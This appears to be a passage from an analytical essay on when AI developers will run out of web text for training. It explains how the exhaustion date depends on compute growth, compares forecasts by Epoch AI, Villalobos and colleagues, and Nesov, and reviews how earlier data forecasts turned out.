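Calculating the exhaustion date requires a forecast of compute as well as an estimate of the text on the web. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers will get from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 2025 to the 4.8e28 FLOP implied by the stock of text in 3.0 years, in mid-2028. If compute only doubles each year, they will need 6.6 years, until early 2032.

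### How the date moves with compute

The table extends this to slower growth. In the third column the stock stays at 400 trillion tokens, and in the fourth it grows 10% a year from that level in mid-2025.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in text needed per year | Text runs out, fixed stock | Text runs out, growing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 2.1× | 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 2.5× | 1.6× | 2030 | 2031 |
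| 2× | 1.4× | 2032 | 2034 |
| 1.4× | 1.2× | 2039 | 2056 |

Epoch AI measured the 2.5-fold rate for new AI chips. The 1.4-fold rate is roughly how fast compute would grow if budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved. At that rate, the text developers need grows 18% a year, so a stock growing 10% a year nearly keeps up. The web's growth hardly matters when compute is growing quickly, but in this slower case it moves the date by 17 years.

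In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated when a small stock of high-quality text and a much larger stock of low-quality text would run out. They made two projections for each stock, one from past dataset growth and one from a compute forecast. For high-quality text, the median dates were only five months apart, both in 2024. For low-quality text, the median was 2032 based on dataset growth and 2040 based on compute. The small stock would run out while compute was still growing fast, but the large one would last into the years when compute was forecast to grow more slowly.

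A compute slowdown also delays the date when text runs out, so a forecaster who treats the two as separate events can easily go wrong. Suppose someone lowers their forecast of AI progress because scarce chips and electricity will limit compute to doubling each year, then lowers it again because text runs out in 2028. The 2028 date assumed the faster growth they have just ruled out. If compute doubles each year, the text lasts until 2032, so the second reduction comes four years too early.

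The same mistake also distorts probabilities, and can make a forecast too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 40% chance that compute slows, and that the chance of text running out by 2030 is 10% if compute slows and 80% if it doesn't. The overall chance that text runs out by 2030 is then 52%. The next table compares the correct result with the result of multiplying 40% and 52% as if the two events were independent.

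| Outcome by 2030 | Treated as independent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slows and text runs out | 21% | 4% |
| Only one of the two happens | 50% | 84% |
| Neither happens | 29% | 12% |

Assuming independence makes the worst outcome look five times as likely as it is, and trouble-free scaling more than twice as likely. In this example, developers will very probably meet one obstacle but are unlikely to meet both.

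Nor do the two dates count as separate evidence that something will happen in 2028, since both come mostly from the same compute forecast.

Running out of text could itself slow the growth of compute, because investors have less reason to pay for larger runs if models stop improving. Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A forecaster can include this effect, but the slowdown then has to come after the text runs out, or shortly before if investors see it coming.

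### If a common cause drove both

If some common cause instead kept the stock of text growing as the square root of compute, or 2.1-fold a year at recent rates, datasets and the stock would grow equally fast. Datasets that held a tenth of the stock in 2025 would still hold a tenth in 2035, so there would be no exhaustion date to forecast. A forecaster who heard that TSMC had delayed a factory would expect slower growth in text as well as in compute.

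A delay in building a chip factory postpones the date when training text runs out but doesn't change how much text is on the web. Similarly, a better count of web pages would change a forecaster's estimate of the stock of text but give them no reason to change their estimate of chip production. If the stock turned out to be twice as large, the text would last 11 months longer with compute growing 4.5-fold a year, or two years longer with compute only doubling each year.

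Errors about the stock therefore affect only one forecast, while errors about compute affect both. Compute is the better choice for anyone who can study just one of the two quantities.

The match between the amount of training text and the compute available to train on it gives forecasters no reason to expect the web to grow faster when chip production does, or chip production to level off when the text is used up.

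### Limits as amounts of compute

A forecaster can avoid counting a cause twice by estimating how large a training run each resource would allow in a given year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) did this for four possible limits.

| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
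| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data, including images, video and audio | 450–23,000 trillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Latency is the delay before one step of a calculation can pass its result to the next. A model learns from its data in batches, and no batch can start until the one before it finishes. Larger models need more batches, and each batch has to pass through more layers. Beyond some size, a training run can't finish in a reasonable time, however many chips the developer has.

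Epoch AI estimated that a training run spread across several sites might have about 8 gigawatts of power by 2030. It expected US data centres to grow from 40 to about 90 gigawatts by then, with ordinary computing using 60 and leaving 30 for AI. The largest developer might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run.

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. If less power is available, the power limit falls but the others don't change. The lowest limit determines how large a run can be, so forecasters don't have to guess whether several dated events are independent.

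Epoch AI's power estimate already looks low. Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026 alone, as much as Epoch AI had allowed for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030. If power is easier to get than Epoch AI thought, data ranks higher among the limits on AI growth.

The conclusion that power and chips will limit training before data does depends on developers using more than new web text. Epoch AI calculated that the text on the indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, would support a run of only 8e28 FLOP. A compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI made up the difference by assuming that images and video could each contribute about as much as text. It left out text written by models, which would raise the ceiling further if training on it works.

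Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data between chips and memory begins to hold back training above 2e28 FLOP, unless developers can process much larger batches. That limit is within a factor of 2.4 of the text-implied compute, even though the speed of chip connections does not depend on how much people write.

If the compute for the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4, it reaches 2e28 FLOP in late 2027, the text-implied level in mid-2028 and Epoch AI's 2e29 in mid-2029. The levels span a factor of ten, but the dates fall within 19 months because compute grows tenfold in a year and a half. All the dates depend on this growth rate, so several obstacles due around 2028 are weaker evidence than independent warnings would be. If compute grew half as fast, every date would move back.

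Some of these obstacles also slow the growth itself. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger data centres take longer to build. xAI finished the first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's newer data have Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so lead times have been shorter than expected in at least this case. If lead times do lengthen, they will also delay the exhaustion date.

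### Forecasts that follow a path through time

Nesov calculated that the computing power of leading training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, mostly because developers spent more on each one. On that path, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable. Once spending stopped growing, compute could grow only as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase he expected from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

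He wrote this in 2025, and spending has grown since. Dylan Patel estimates that the whole industry is investing over $1 trillion in 2026. A single system costing $770 billion would still be extraordinary, but its cost would no longer exceed the industry's annual spending.

Nesov derives the amount of text developers need from the compute forecast, so he doesn't count the slowdown twice. His 2028 system could train a model with 5e28 FLOP. At his ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, that model would need 1,400 trillion tokens, 3.5 times the effective stock. In his account, text runs short while compute is still growing fast, and compute growth slows later for a different reason.

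With the 20-to-1 rule, his forecast is very sensitive to small changes. His 5e28 FLOP is almost exactly the text-implied compute, so budgets would stop growing just as developers needed the whole stock. If budgets stopped growing at half that level, closing the gap at 1.4-fold growth a year would take another two years with a fixed stock, and four and a half with a stock growing 10% a year. At today's growth rate, it would take five months. A forecaster who expects a slowdown close to the text-implied level can't give a precise date for when the stock will run out.

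Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that current trends will continue unless there is a clear reason they shouldn't. The largest models of 2030 would then use about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by 1,000 gives 5e29 FLOP, and a run of that size would need 1,300 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI acknowledged that human-written text might run out before then, but thought that data as a whole would not. The reasons it gave for a possible slowdown were changes in investment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a major shift in how developers build AI.

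The report also gives separate growth rates of four- to fivefold a year for compute and 2.7-fold a year for datasets. If both trends continued, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year, tokens per parameter would rise about elevenfold in five years. A forecaster who extends both trends is therefore implicitly forecasting a steep rise in overtraining.

Other forecasts leave text out. When Filan asked Sevilla how far away human-level AI was, Sevilla gave a rough spoken estimate that compute would grow fourfold a year to about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, and then perhaps by another ten orders of magnitude by 2050. He made no adjustment at 5e28 FLOP. He did add that somewhere above 1e36 FLOP a year, the heat from the computers might melt the Earth. Nesov's 1.4-fold annual growth would give fewer than three orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2050.

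Filan then suggested that compute had been a good guide to what AI could do only because there was always enough good human text to train on. If the text ran out in 2028, forecasters might have to think much harder about algorithms and other kinds of data. Sevilla said this remained to be seen, but guessed that data would not be the main bottleneck because developers would find a way round any shortage.

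Filan's concern is reasonable for anyone who predicts abilities from compute. The past relation between compute and abilities comes from years when developers with more compute could also use more text. After the exhaustion date, a tenfold increase in compute goes to a different mixture of repeated text, larger models and reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet measured how much that mixture improves abilities at such a scale.

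### Whether human-level AI needs a new idea

Filan also drew a bolder conclusion, suggesting that at least one big idea must come before human-level AI. He used Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which converts a model's loss into the length of text it could write before a reader could tell it from a human's. A model that can pass for a person over a tweet needs far less compute than one that can do so over a scientific paper. With this method, he estimated that AI roughly as smart as people would take about 1e30 to 3e35 FLOP, but the web has only enough text to train a model with 5e28 FLOP.

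The argument assumes that human-level AI needs at least 1e30 FLOP with current methods, and that current methods can't make good use of more than 5e28. If either assumption is wrong, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Sevilla disputed the first. He regarded the Direct Approach as an upper bound, since writing a useful paper is easier than writing one that nobody can distinguish from a human's. He also warned against taking the numbers seriously, because researchers didn't understand which abilities appear at which scale. His own guess was spread about evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1e26 to 1e36 FLOP, which gives a 27% chance that human-level AI needs less compute than the text supports. Filan tried a wider range, from 1e26 to 1e40, which lowers the chance to 19%. So even on Sevilla's figures the text would probably run out first, but Filan's "at least one" would be likely rather than a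 firm lower bound.

At the bottom of the range, the second assumption is weaker than it looks. A compute-optimal run of 1e30 FLOP needs about 1,800 trillion tokens, 4.6 times the effective stock. But adding images and video to the indexed web raises the implied compute to 1.4e30 FLOP, if they are worth as much as Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Developers already train on images, so training on more of them would hardly count as a big idea.

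They could also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could be worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The loss formula shows what it would cost. Suppose both of its exponents are 0.3, and set the error from limited text in a compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens to 1. The error from limited model size is then also 1. A compute-optimal run of 1e30 FLOP would have 4.6 times as many parameters and tokens. To match it without more text, a developer would need a model m times as large, where:

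1 + m^(−0.3) = 2 × 4.6^(−0.3)

This gives m of about 80 and a run of about 4e30 FLOP, four times the compute of the run it matches. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers would reach that level about a year after reaching 1e30. The formula probably overstates how well very large models perform, as experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest, so the compute needed could be much higher. At the top of Filan's range, a run of 3e35 FLOP would need 2,500 times the effective stock, far more than a larger model could make up for.

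Ordinary improvements in training, which come from many modest ideas rather than one breakthrough, could also close the smaller gap. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8. At the central rate, going from 4.8e28 to 1e30, a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude, would take a little over three years. Reaching 3e35, a gap of 6.8 orders, would take 17 years. An unknown share of this progress saves compute without saving text.

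Sevilla's other reply was that the idea might not be very big. It could be as simple as using text that models write and finding that it works. He described compute as the "taut" constraint in 2024, meaning the one holding developers back, and expected them to become creative once data became the taut one.

If he is right, running out of text might require surprisingly little extra compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a model with ten times the compute used for its existing one, using only text that the existing model writes. The existing model reasons step by step, spending ten times the usual compute on each token, which Epoch AI estimated raises the quality of its writing to that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Writing a token normally takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so writing one this way takes 20. The new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters,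 so this equals about 6.3 FLOP per parameter of the new model. Training on the token takes 6 FLOP per parameter, so writing the text takes about as much compute as training on it.

Producing the text therefore takes about as much compute as the training, so the developer needs twice the compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that means a delay of less than six months. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because nobody had shown the method working in the main training of a leading model.

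Filan's conclusion holds if an "idea" means anything beyond training ever larger models on ever more web text. Villalobos and colleagues similarly wrote that progress beyond 2030 would require innovations, though they expected developers to find them. The requirement is easy to meet under such a broad definition, since developers have already adopted reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which needs little new text. It remains unknown whether that is enough. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that it was unclear whether human-level AI would need significant algorithmic advances, or how much more scaling it would take. A forecaster who knows that at least one idea is missing still can't tell whether developers will find it in a year or in 20.

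### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. They estimated the stock at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, by counting books, scientific papers and computer code and assuming that these made up 30–50% of a good dataset. In 2024 they moved the date to 2028.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 revision |
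|---|---|---|
| Usable text of good quality (tokens) | 11 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Yearly growth of datasets | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| Median exhaustion date | 2024 | 2028 |

Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for the change. Counting filtered web text as good data made the stock about five times larger, and allowing for repetition multiplied it by another two to five. Together, these changes make the stock 10 to 25 times larger, which is close to the full difference between the two estimates.

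At the growth rate measured in 2022, 27 times as much text would have lasted more than six years longer, until 2030 or later. But datasets were growing faster than the earlier paper had found, and the two large changes partly cancelled, so the projected date moved only about four years later.

The 2022 paper was right about how much text developers would use. Its two projections had datasets reaching the size of the high-quality stock in early or mid-2024, and DBRX and Llama 3 came out that spring, trained on 12 and 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Qwen 3 used 36 trillion, well above 21 trillion, the top of the paper's interval for the whole high-quality stock. Developers reached the supposed limit on schedule and then passed it, because they could use text that the paper hadn't counted as high-quality.

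Another forecast from 2022 failed in the same direction. The paper cites Nostalgebraist's estimate that there wasn't enough data to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which is 5.8 times Chinchilla's size, on about twice as much text per parameter as is compute-optimal.

Forecasts of compute have done better in at least one case. Filan recalled a story about the future that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021. In it, the best model of 2024 had taken 5e25 FLOP to train, the same figure Epoch AI later estimated for Gemini Ultra. One good guess is weak evidence that compute can be forecast, but compute has also followed its trend for over a decade. Both failed forecasts were wrong about which text counted as usable.

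The 2028 date may not slip by another four years, because the estimated stock can't easily grow 27-fold again. That would bring it to about 8,000 trillion tokens, more than twice the estimate for the whole web including private messages. Human-written text can't supply that much, so a revision of that size would have to come from images, video, text written by models, or methods that learn more from each page. A smaller revision could raise the estimate if developers find uses for text they now throw away, or lower it if repeating text works less well on huge datasets, as some recent experiments suggest.

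AI models improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, especially in mathematics and programming. This doesn't contradict the 2028 forecast, because Villalobos and colleagues didn't predict a shortage that early. Their 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The largest disclosed datasets of 2025 held about a tenth of the effective stock.

It also doesn't show that developers can do without new text, because they were free to add text throughout those two years, and the leading ones don't say how much they added. It does show that a model can improve without a matching increase in the size of the training run, as GPT-5 probably did. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning produced breakthrough results on several benchmarks by making better use of compute, and that many researchers had expected something like it.

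Those gains were largest on tasks where a program can check the answer. A forecaster would learn more if a developer disclosed that it had trained several generations of models on the same text and reported how they did in subjects such as history and law, where no program can check the answers.
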